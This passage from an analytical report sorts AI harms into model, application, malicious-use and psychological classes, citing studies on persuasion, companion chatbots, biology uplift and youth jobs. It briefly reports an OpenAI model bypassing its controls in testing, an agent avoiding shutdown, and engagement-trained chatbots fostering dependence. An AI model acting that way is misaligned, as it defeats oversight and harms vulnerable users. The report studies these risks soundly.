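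Rivera and colleagues found related behaviour in 2024, when they let five older models run simulated nations. All five sometimes escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. The two experiments suggest that a government should not expect a model to be cautious just because it can discuss the horrors of nuclear war.

These results are weaker evidence of how likely a real war is. The crises were invented, no lives were at stake, and the rules of a game influence how anyone plays it. Payne's games also had no human players, so they cannot show whether people given the same rules would have been more careful. Developers have since replaced all three of his models. The effect of the deadline may be the most useful result, because deadlines are common in real crises and an official who has to meet one has less time to question a model's advice.

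It is hard to say whether a model that escalates has failed, because that depends on its instructions. Escalation is a failure if the model was told to avoid war, but if it was told to prevail over the opponent, it may have done what its user asked, and a more capable model might do it better. Two models that each gave their own government good advice could also lead to a war that neither side wanted, so this example is partly a structural risk.

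### Young people's jobs in South Korea

Economic dislocation is Minai's clearest case of harm from AI that works as intended, and South Korea has detailed recent figures on it. In August 2026, the Bank of Korea reported that people aged 15 to 29 held 285,000 fewer jobs in June 2026 than in June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of the lost jobs, or 94%. The Korea Times' *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026) reports that youth employment fell by 31.4% in information services, 27.4% in publishing (which includes software), 16.6% in computer programming and 11.6% in professional services. Over the same period, people in their fifties gained 230,000 jobs, 173,000 of them in AI-exposed industries.

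AI could produce this pattern by making experienced staff more productive and doing the routine work that firms used to give to beginners. But the bank also pointed to other causes. Hong (2026) lists three of them in *AI 시대, 먼저 사라진 청년 일자리* ("In the age of AI, young people's jobs went first"): digital firms hired too many people during the pandemic and have since cut back, employers increasingly prefer applicants with experience, and remote work gives beginners fewer chances to learn from colleagues, which makes experienced staff relatively more valuable.

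The bank also thought that South Korea's shrinking population may have contributed significantly, but that alone would not explain why the losses were so concentrated in AI-exposed industries. The correction after the pandemic is harder to rule out, because the digital firms that had hired too many people are in many of the same industries that can make most use of AI. Either the correction or AI would reduce youth employment in the same places at the same time. Qiao and colleagues therefore note that the study cannot isolate AI's causal effect. Oh Sam-il, who leads the bank's employment research, said AI accelerates existing changes in hiring but would be hard to call the main cause.

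Other figures are also evidence against a simple story of mass replacement. Average unemployment among young graduates fell after 2022, from 8.2% to 7%, though it fell further among less educated young people, from 8% to 5.4%. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* reports that most of the main employment indicators had changed little, while young people's share of new hires dropped from an average of 36.9% in 2014–2019 to 29.3% in 2024–2026. *Chip-led growth, AI erode youth job quality* (Jun, 2026) reports that in October the bank also blamed young people's poor job prospects on inflexible labour-market institutions and the country's reliance on computer chips, an industry that creates relatively few regular jobs.

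South Korea's central bank found that youth employment fell severely in industries that used AI to replace human tasks, but that the effect was limited in those that used it to assist workers, according to Xinhua's *AI proliferation threatens S. Korean youth jobs, central bank report warns* (2026). Because this compares different industries, the gap may simply reflect that assistance is more common where the work is harder to automate. Still, the finding suggests that the outcome depends partly on how employers choose to use AI.

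### Why Minai thinks technology alone cannot deal with this class

Minai argues that technology alone cannot deal with application risks. Driverless taxis are the strongest evidence against this, because engineering has evidently made them much safer than the average human driver on the streets they use. But people still have to decide which streets the taxis can use, how safe is safe enough, and who pays when one injures someone.

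His argument is much stronger when a system causes harm by working well. Making a weapon more accurate does not resolve the ICRC's objection to delegating decisions about life and death, and a more capable office program may replace more clerks. Better face recognition can make lawful surveillance more effective for repression. In these cases, people have to decide what they are willing to hand over, and improving the system may make that decision more urgent.

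Competition can make it difficult to hold back alone. An army that requires a person to approve every strike may fear an enemy that does not. A firm that keeps training beginners pays for them now, and a rival that trains nobody can hire them away once they are experienced. The Bank of Korea recommended that the government stop basing its youth employment subsidies on the number of people a firm hires and instead support training and work experience. This would make it cheaper for firms to keep training beginners, without changing the technology.

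## Malicious-use risks: when the source is a person's purpose

A malicious-use risk starts with someone who intends harm or wants something they have no right to, whereas an employer who stops hiring junior clerks usually means them no harm. Minai's examples are misinformation, cybercrime, harmful artefacts (which could include weapons) and oppressive surveillance. Forgers, thieves, poisoners and secret police all existed before AI, so Minai argues that people create these risks and AI amplifies them.

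AI can amplify a harmful act by making it cheaper, letting less skilled people carry it out, letting one person repeat it many more times, or making it harder to detect. Lower costs can make a fraud profitable at scale even if each attempt is less likely to succeed. Suppose a swindler spends €2 worth of time on each message, and one recipient in a thousand pays €500. The average message brings in 50 cents, so the fraud loses money. Now suppose a language model writes and sends each message for one cent, but so clumsily that only one recipient in ten thousand pays. The average message now brings in 5 cents, for a profit of 4 cents. A million messages earn the swindler €40,000 from 100 victims.

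Wages have also limited surveillance. A state that wants to hear ten minutes of calls a day from each of a million citizens needs nearly 21,000 people listening eight hours a day. Software that transcribes and searches the calls replaces most of these listeners, including any who might have refused the work or talked about it.

In both cases the wish came first, as Minai says, and without it AI would have had nothing to amplify. His argument is weaker when AI supplies a missing skill. Someone who wants to build a weapon but doesn't know how poses little danger. If a model provides the knowledge, the risk comes from both the person's wish and the model's help. Bengio and colleagues see signs of this in data theft and ransomware. They judge that AI has contributed little to the overall increase in such attacks, but that some attackers would probably not have acted without it.

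### Crime and cyberattacks

Bengio and colleagues say there is now strong evidence that criminal groups and state-backed hackers use AI. Underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attack requires. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people involved only in critical decisions. In a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, an AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws, so the result does not show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

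It is much harder to establish whether AI has increased the number of attacks. One security company counted 87% more ransomware attacks on industrial organisations than the year before, but Bengio and colleagues think other factors mattered more than AI. Some increases may also reflect better detection. Bengio and colleagues do consider it very likely that AI contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes. That is plausible, since these crimes consist largely of writing and impersonation, which generative AI does well.

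European agencies have since described the same trend. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, concluded that AI is industrialising attacks and shortening the time attackers need to exploit a weakness, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). Europol's *The blueprint of criminal opportunism* lists AI, digital platforms and encrypted communication among the means criminal networks use to expand their operations "while minimising risk" to themselves. Neither finding includes an estimate of how much AI contributes.

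In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out alone from start to finish. By November, Qiao and colleagues reported that models with explicit instructions and network access had completed multistep attacks on undefended test networks, but not full attacks on well-defended targets. They also cite an incident in which an OpenAI model bypassed its controls during testing and affected real infrastructure. This incident complicates the claim that people create these risks. The model used a hacker's skills, but its testers did not intend the damage. Since no person's purpose explains the break-in, it is not a malicious-use risk, even though it resembles cybercrime.

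### Whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory

Reducing the skill required could do the most damage in biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But a written test cannot show whether a beginner who reads good advice can do the work by hand.

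In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one group could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together represented the steps of producing a virus.

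Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success anywhere from slightly less likely to more than twice as likely.

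So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it does not show that AI was useless. It does count against effects as large as experts and experienced forecasters had expected. They had predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show careful handling.

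The result may overstate or understate what a real attacker could achieve. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, but an attacker with some training might recognise bad advice that a novice would follow. The models have also improved greatly since the summer of 2025. One reason the participants struggled was that the models often made mistakes when analysing genetic sequences, and newer models may make fewer of them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

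### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

Propagandists have long been able to print lies cheaply, but talking with each reader took a person's time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people on how well AI does this job. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a person, and rated it again.

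The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. The charity result supports Minai's view that the purpose comes from people, since a fraudster could use the same ability to collect for a fake charity.

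AI was more persuasive mainly because it produced more text. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, but false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were poor at noticing when their partner was making things up. Someone who uses a fast model to deceive people therefore has little need for true claims. However, AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

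These participants were paid to take part in a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot and, after four weeks, randomly assigned some of them to a version that secretly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

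Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. If the policy had been on a ballot, the covert chatbot would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation by about 21. The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Those who did changed their opinions only slightly, presumably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

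The two experiments are compatible because one measured how much a conversation persuades people, while the other's estimate also reflected the chance of having one. If the estimates of 1 and 21 points are right, a propagandist would need to hold open conversations with about one person in 21 to match the effect of covertly influencing everyone. Velez and colleagues modelled a company that controls a chatbot and wants to stay hidden, not a foreign government that runs thousands of fake accounts and does not care if some are caught. Their chosen issue probably made people easier to persuade than a heated election would, but their instructions were deliberately restrained.

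### Hidden fakes and reported incidents

People often cannot tell when they are dealing with AI. Bengio and colleagues describe one study in which participants mistook text from GPT-4o for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation, and another in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Warning labels on AI-generated videos raised the share that viewers correctly identified from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Detection software does about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual test sets. Fakes that combine video, sound and text seem easier to spot.

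Harm that victims fail to notice is also hard to count. The most widely used figures come from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It collects media reports of AI incidents and of hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. Qiao and colleagues give about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for January to August 2026. The monthly average rose from 225 in 2024 to 383 in 2025 and at least 575 in 2026.

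Those figures do not show that harm more than doubled. Software gathers the news stories and groups them into events, so a change in the software or its sources can change the total. Like the AI Incident Database, the monitor depends on what journalists choose to cover. If they covered 2% of cases one year and 4% the next, the count would double with no change in the number of cases. The records also include disputes over automated decisions, which need not involve malicious use.

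Many victims of fraud or sexual deepfakes say nothing out of embarrassment or fear, but surveys can reach some of them. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made fake intimate images of them without their consent. That is roughly 350 people in a single sample, compared with about 2,700 media records of AI incidents and hazards of every kind in 2024. Surveys miss victims who do not know that the images exist, but their known sample size makes it possible to calculate a rate. Repeating the survey every year would reveal more about the trend than counting media reports does.

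### What counts as an "inappropriate" purpose

Minai's definition covers "inappropriate" as well as illicit purposes, so it includes a government that lawfully uses face recognition to track its critics. But someone has to judge what is inappropriate. The government will say that it is keeping public order with a system that works as intended, and on that account the harm would be an application risk.

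Bengio and colleagues avoid the word "malicious" and define misuse as the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. This is clearer than Minai's definition but narrower. It excludes a student who hands in a chatbot's essay as her own to get a good mark, because she doesn't intend to hurt anyone. Minai's definition probably includes her, although "malicious" is a harsh word for what she did.

Careless use is harder to classify. Suppose a hospital clerk pastes patients' records into a public chatbot to finish a summary before going home. She has broken the hospital's rules and exposed private information, but her purpose was proper. The definition, read literally, excludes her because only her method was inappropriate. A hasty reader might still class her with a blackmailer who steals the records.

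A better test is whether the user's plan depends on harming, deceiving or coercing someone. The blackmailer needs to frighten the victim, the student needs to fool the examiner, and the government needs to watch people who don't want to be watched. A company that secretly instructs its chatbot to change users' political views also meets the test, even where this is legal. The clerk does not, because her plan works even if nobody else sees the records.

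That means her case is not a malicious-use risk, and which other class it belongs to, if any, depends on what the hospital did. If the hospital's computers should have blocked the chatbot, the fault lies in how the hospital set up access, which is a model risk. If the hospital had approved the chatbot for summaries without thinking about privacy, she used it as intended, and the exposure is an application risk. If the hospital had forbidden the chatbot but had no practical way to block it, neither class fits her case well.

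## Psychological risks: when harm comes through what people believe, feel or stop doing

AI can also harm people through what they believe about it, feel towards it or stop doing for themselves. Minai describes three ways this can happen. People may think a decision is fair because a machine calculated it (the illusion of objectivity). They may respond to a machine as if it were a person (the illusion of humanness). They may also hand over so much of their thinking that they can no longer manage without the machine (cognitive outsourcing).

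Minai puts these risks in a separate class because he expects them to reshape society in ways that policy cannot control. A government can recall a faulty product or prosecute a fraudster, but it would struggle to stop millions of people from gradually coming to prefer a chatbot's advice to a friend's. He also considers this class the most neglected. Both claims are harder to defend now than when he wrote the essay.

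### The illusion of objectivity

Suppose a bank's program rejects a woman's loan application. If a loan officer had rejected it, she might have suspected prejudice and complained, but she accepts the program's decision because a calculation seems impartial. Yet the program may reproduce loan officers' prejudices because it was trained on their past decisions, which is a model risk. The psychological risk is that she and others like her never appeal, so the bank has less reason to look for the bias.

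Researchers have mostly studied automation bias, a related tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook a problem because the system fails to flag it, which Bengio and colleagues say also happens with automated systems in aviation.

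Distrust can cost more than trust when a system is usually right. Suppose a program gives correct advice in 95 cases out of 100. Someone who always follows it makes 5 mistakes. Someone who spots all 5 errors but wrongly overrides a tenth of the correct advice makes

95 × 1/10 = 9.5 mistakes

A campaign that only made people more suspicious of AI could therefore lead to worse decisions.

People also follow bad advice for reasons that have little to do with objectivity. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if they viewed AI favourably, which fits Minai's explanation, but also if a correction took extra effort. Some people therefore probably accept a machine's answer because checking it is tedious. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists,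 found that time pressure increased the influence of AI suggestions on their final judgements. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, although this could also lead them to ignore good advice.

These experiments are only indirect evidence for the illusion of objectivity, because they measure whether people follow a machine's advice, whereas the woman at the bank only has to decide whether to object. To test Minai's idea directly, researchers could give people the same unfair refusal, tell half that a program made the decision and half that a person did, and compare how many in each group appeal.

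### The illusion of humanness

In the mid-1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program called ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each typed sentence for a keyword, swapped the pronouns where necessary, and put part of the sentence into a template. "I am unhappy at home" might produce "How long have you been unhappy at home?" When the program found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". ELIZA contained no information about homes or unhappiness. Even so, Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

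The secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, so "illusion" is a slightly misleading word. People can respond to software as they would to a person without believing it is one. Today's companion chatbots give people far more to respond to, since they can converse fluently on any subject and remember earlier conversations. Some have tens of millions of active users, according to Bengio and colleagues.

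Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion, as Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't, but Gallup's researchers point out that this is only a correlation. Lonely people may turn to AI, AI may make people lonelier, or something else in their lives may explain both. About 93% of the respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the remaining 7% had all used an AI companion, they would be only about a fifth of those who had (7 ÷ 33), so most young people with an AI companion also have a close human friend.

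It is also unclear whether heavy use causes harm or results from it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Participants who talked for longer ended the study lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they were at the start. But the participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether people would have been better off without one.

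In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to join a control group that played word games. Both groups did this for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

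Within the Replika group, people who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it had affected their human relationships more. Guingrich and Graziano did not randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed, so this finding is a correlation too. It also does not show harm. Participants rated the effect from 1 (harmful) to 7 (helpful), and the researchers measured the distance from the neutral score of 4. Someone who found Replika very helpful and someone who found it very harmful would therefore get the same result:

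|7 − 4| = |1 − 4| = 3

A larger trial did vary how humanlike the AI was. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal calculations of an open-weight model to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, described feelings and claimed to have experiences of their own. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

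At first, people found the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people using the warmer models felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points, and became more interested in future AI companionship. Their emotional and social health was no better. Across all the versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of developing dependence. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal matters.

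Moderately warm models produced the most attachment, while the warmest put people off. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become steadily warmer, and that typical 2025 models were fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment. Developers often train models on people's reactions to single conversations, which is when warmth appeals most. The attachment therefore comes partly from how developers build the model, so it is both a model risk and a psychological risk.

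The trials say much more about typical users than about the few who may suffer most. Bengio and colleagues report an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people. But in a trial of Guingrich and Graziano's size, one would expect to find

183 × 0.0015 ≈ 0.3

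of a person. A companion could therefore be harmless to almost everyone in such a trial and still do serious damage to many people worldwide. Bengio and colleagues note that people with existing mental health problems tend to use AI more heavily and may be more susceptible to having their symptoms amplified, though they found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular illness.

### Cognitive outsourcing

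Cognitive outsourcing, the use of aids to spare mental effort, becomes a risk when people lose an ability they still need. People have always used such aids, and someone who writes a shopping list has not lost the ability to remember things. A student who gets full marks with a chatbot's help may have learned a great deal or nothing, so researchers have to test students without the chatbot to find out.

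Qiao and colleagues cite *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), an experiment by Bastani and co-authors with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Students who practised maths with an AI tool that could give them the answers did better during practice, but in a later exam without it they scored about 17% lower than students who had never had AI. Another version of the tool, which held back the answers and gave hints prepared with teachers, largely prevented this loss.

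Trained professionals can lose skills too. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began working with it. They also cite a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower, but this is a correlation between two self-reported measures.

Losing a skill may be a reasonable price for a better tool. Suppose doctors used to find 80 of every 100 tumours, now find 90 with AI, and would find only 75 if it failed. If the AI works for a share *p* of the time, they find on average

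90*p* + 75(1 − *p*)

which is more than 80 whenever *p* is above one third. Patients as a whole are much better off with a reliable tool, although those examined during an outage are worse off than before. The doctors may also become less able to notice when the AI is wrong. Bengio and colleagues report a similar worry among some researchers, that people whose own judgement has declined will be worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, but they describe such wider effects as highly speculative.

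Outsourcing can also reduce contact with other people, even for users who never treat a chatbot as a friend. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, 84% of whom used it most often for productivity. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect roughly equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to AI.

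Loneliness was still lower two weeks after the experiment, although only 442 people answered the follow-up questionnaire. Unlike the surveys and the comparison of heavy and light users, the experiment provides evidence of cause and effect. But the participants knew which group they were in, and some may have made a special effort to see friends. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. General emotional state and psychological well-being did not improve significantly.

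### Whether this is the most neglected class

Minai's claim that researchers neglect these risks has become harder to defend. Most of the experiments described here date from 2025 or 2026. Bengio and colleagues devote part of their report to "human autonomy", and Qiao and colleagues make "social cognition and structural risks" one of their five main areas.

Psychological risks may still receive less attention than they deserve. Qiao and colleagues judge the current harm in their area to be limited, though likely to accumulate, and see the most pressing problems in crime, false information and critical systems. Bengio and colleagues say there is little research on the long-term effects of sustained chatbot use, and independent researchers have limited access to data on real conversations. A four-week trial cannot show how growing up with an AI companion affects a person.

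Attention within the class is also uneven. Companion chatbots have prompted large trials and new laws, but far fewer trials or laws address whether people give up their right to appeal when a machine makes the decision. Nobody can show that the whole class is the most neglected, because that would require comparing the research and money devoted to each class with the harm it might cause, and there are no good enough estimates of that harm.

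### Whether regulation can reach these risks

Several governments have made rules for chatbots that affect people in this way. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to tell users they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's law, SB 243, followed in January 2026, after parents blamed chatbots for their children's deaths. It requires a similar notice whenever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Both states require operators to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts, and California allows people injured by a violation to sue.

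The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use deliberately manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as a person's age, to distort behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. It also requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers remain aware of automation bias. China's internet regulator went further in December 2025, proposing to make providers of humanlike chatbots assess how dependent their users are and intervene in cases of addiction.

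Regulation can therefore address these risks, but the American notices may do little about attachment. They tell users that they are talking to an AI, which many attached users already know. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, and participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues still saw the AI, on average, as more like a tool than a friend. Those participants also became attached in conversations of five to ten minutes, too short to trigger a three-hour reminder. The notices are better suited to a child who thinks the AI is a person or a user who talks all night.

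A regulator could instead regulate the warmth itself, since developers can adjust it. For example, it could require developers to test a chatbot's effects on users over several weeks before release, because a model that pleases people in a single conversation may look much less attractive over that period. The regulator would still have to decide how much warmth is too much, and some users would object to losing a companion they like. The rule would also have to cover general-purpose assistants, because most of the British adults in the trial who had used AI for companionship or emotional support had used this kind.

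Outsourcing is harder to regulate through the product, because the same chatbot can explain a proof to one student and write it for another. Schools can hold exams without AI, and employers can run what Bengio and colleagues call "reliance drills" to check whether staff depend on it too much. But people often hand work to AI because it is convenient, so rules that make them work unaided remove some of the benefit and are likely to meet resistance.

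## A procedure for finding the source, with worked cases

Minai defines his classes but gives no procedure for choosing between them. Every class already includes cases that also fit another, such as taxi crashes at dusk and chatbots that developers make too warm. Anyone entering such a case on an incident form needs a rule for classifying it, but two faults in the definitions make one hard to find.

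### Two faults in the definitions

Minai's definitions of model risk and application risk overlap because both include the word "used". The earlier sections describe model risks as coming from how people build, train, access and *run* a system, but this wording hides the overlap without removing it. Suppose a council buys a program that picks out benefit claims for investigation, and its staff run it every night on records that are a month old. The program flags people who have since reported a new job. This could be an application risk, because the staff are using the program for its intended purpose, or a model risk, because they are running it on old records. A more useful test is whether the program was working as it was supposed to. If the supplier's manual requires current records, it was not, and the council has a model risk.

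The psychological class has a different fault. Minai defines the other four classes by where a harm begins, but this one by whether the harm passes through a person's mind, so a harm can fit two classes at once. For example, a fraud can begin with the fraudster and work through the victim's misplaced trust.

Dropping the psychological class would remove the overlap, but no remaining class would fit well when a chatbot correctly says what time polls closed in the last election and a voter assumes that time applies today. The alternative is to keep all five classes and consider them in a fixed order.

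### Four questions in a fixed order

The following procedure is original to this report, not taken from Minai. It starts with one event and one harm, because a heading such as "deaths linked to chatbots" covers too many different cases to have a single source. The person sorting the case asks four questions, and the first "yes" identifies the main source.

| Order | Short name | Question | Main source if the answer is yes |
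|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose | Did someone pursue an illicit or inappropriate purpose? | Malicious use |
| 2 | Aim | Did the system pursue an aim nobody gave it? | Essential |
| 3 | Specification | Would the harm have been avoided had the system worked as specified? | Model |
| 4 | Trust | Did the harm pass through a user's trust, attachment or dependence? | Psychological |

If all four answers are "no", the case is an application risk.

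The purpose question uses the test from the section on malicious use, which is whether the person's plan depends on harming, deceiving or coercing someone. In the aim question, an "aim" can be an intermediate one. For example, if a company gives an agent the goal of keeping a service online and the agent avoids a shutdown to do so, preventing the shutdown is an aim that nobody gave it.

"As specified" means consistent with what the developer and the operator had said the system would and would not do, whether in a manual, in its instructions or in public. If they had said nothing on the point, the answer is "no". In the trust question, a "user" is anyone who deals with the system or its output, even without knowing that AI is involved.

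After finding the main source, the sorter asks of each remaining class whether the harm would have happened without something that belongs to that class. If it would not have happened, the class is a contributing source. This step relies on Minai's definitions rather than the four questions, because the questions can miss a contributing source. For example, if a system perfectly meets a bad specification, the answer to the specification question is "no", but the specification is still part of how people built the system, so it can be a contributing model source.

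Other researchers have used similar questions. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions. Three of these are close to the questions about purpose, aim and specification: whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from humans or AI, and whether the AI succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do want. Chin does not rank the dimensions or reduce them to one class, and can enter "variable" where either answer is possible. This describes a risk more fully, but it does not show which team in an organisation should deal with a case first. TASRA, a 2023 taxonomy of societal-scale AI risks, does assign each risk to a single class, using a decision tree.

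### A death after long conversations with a chatbot

Minai mentions the death of a Belgian man who had talked for six weeks to Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. The man, whom the Belgian press called Pierre, had become very anxious about climate change and had withdrawn from his family and friends. According to a Vice report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), the chatbot professed love and jealousy, and his widow said it encouraged him to end his life. She believes he would still be alive without it.

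Minai's account of the model behind the chatbot needs checking because other accounts are confusing. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) names GPT-J, but the explanation below it refers to a "ChatGPT-based chatbot". Vice calls the model an open-source "GPT-4 alternative", which a hasty reader could mistake for GPT-4. The model was Chai's own version of GPT-J, an open-weight model made by the research group EleutherAI, not by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and GPT-4.

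The correction matters because it shows who shaped the chatbot's behaviour. Chai's co-founder Thomas Rialan told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, since Chai itself had made the model more emotional and engaging. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company did this. Chai first trained GPT-J further on novels and other literature, then trained a smaller model to predict whether a reply would keep the user interested. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it. The chatbot drafted several replies to each user message, four in the early experiments, and sent the one that the smaller model scored highest.

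In tests on groups of at least 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. Irvine and colleagues also tried scoring replies by users' star ratings and by how often users asked for a different reply. None of these signals measures whether a conversation is good for the user, and replies that kept a lonely person talking compulsively would score very well on the first. The paper shows what the company was trying to achieve at the time, but not which version Pierre used.

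The answer on purpose is "no", because on the available evidence nobody at Chai wanted to harm Pierre, and the app's slogan, "Chat with AI bots", identified the chatbots as AI. The answer on aim is also "no", because Chai had given the system the aim of keeping people talking. The specification question is harder. Chai added a notice offering help to users who mention suicide only after it heard of the death, so there was no such safeguard to fail before then. Unless the chatbot broke some other promise Chai had made, the system worked as specified. The answer on trust is "yes", because a researcher at the Belgian university KU Leuven described an extremely strong emotional dependence. The main source is psychological, and the engagement training and the missing safeguard are contributing model sources.

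This result shows a weakness in the specification question. When a company promises very little about its product, few failures break those promises, so they tend to fall outside the model class. The question would cover more of these failures if "specified" included what any reasonable customer expects, such as that the product won't encourage people to die. But sorters would then disagree about what is reasonable. The procedure therefore keeps the narrower meaning and relies on the list of contributing sources to record the bad design.

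A lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much can depend on the same question. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that OpenAI put engagement before safety, and that ChatGPT formed a relationship with their son while drawing him away from people who could have supported him. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their complaint, which calls the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

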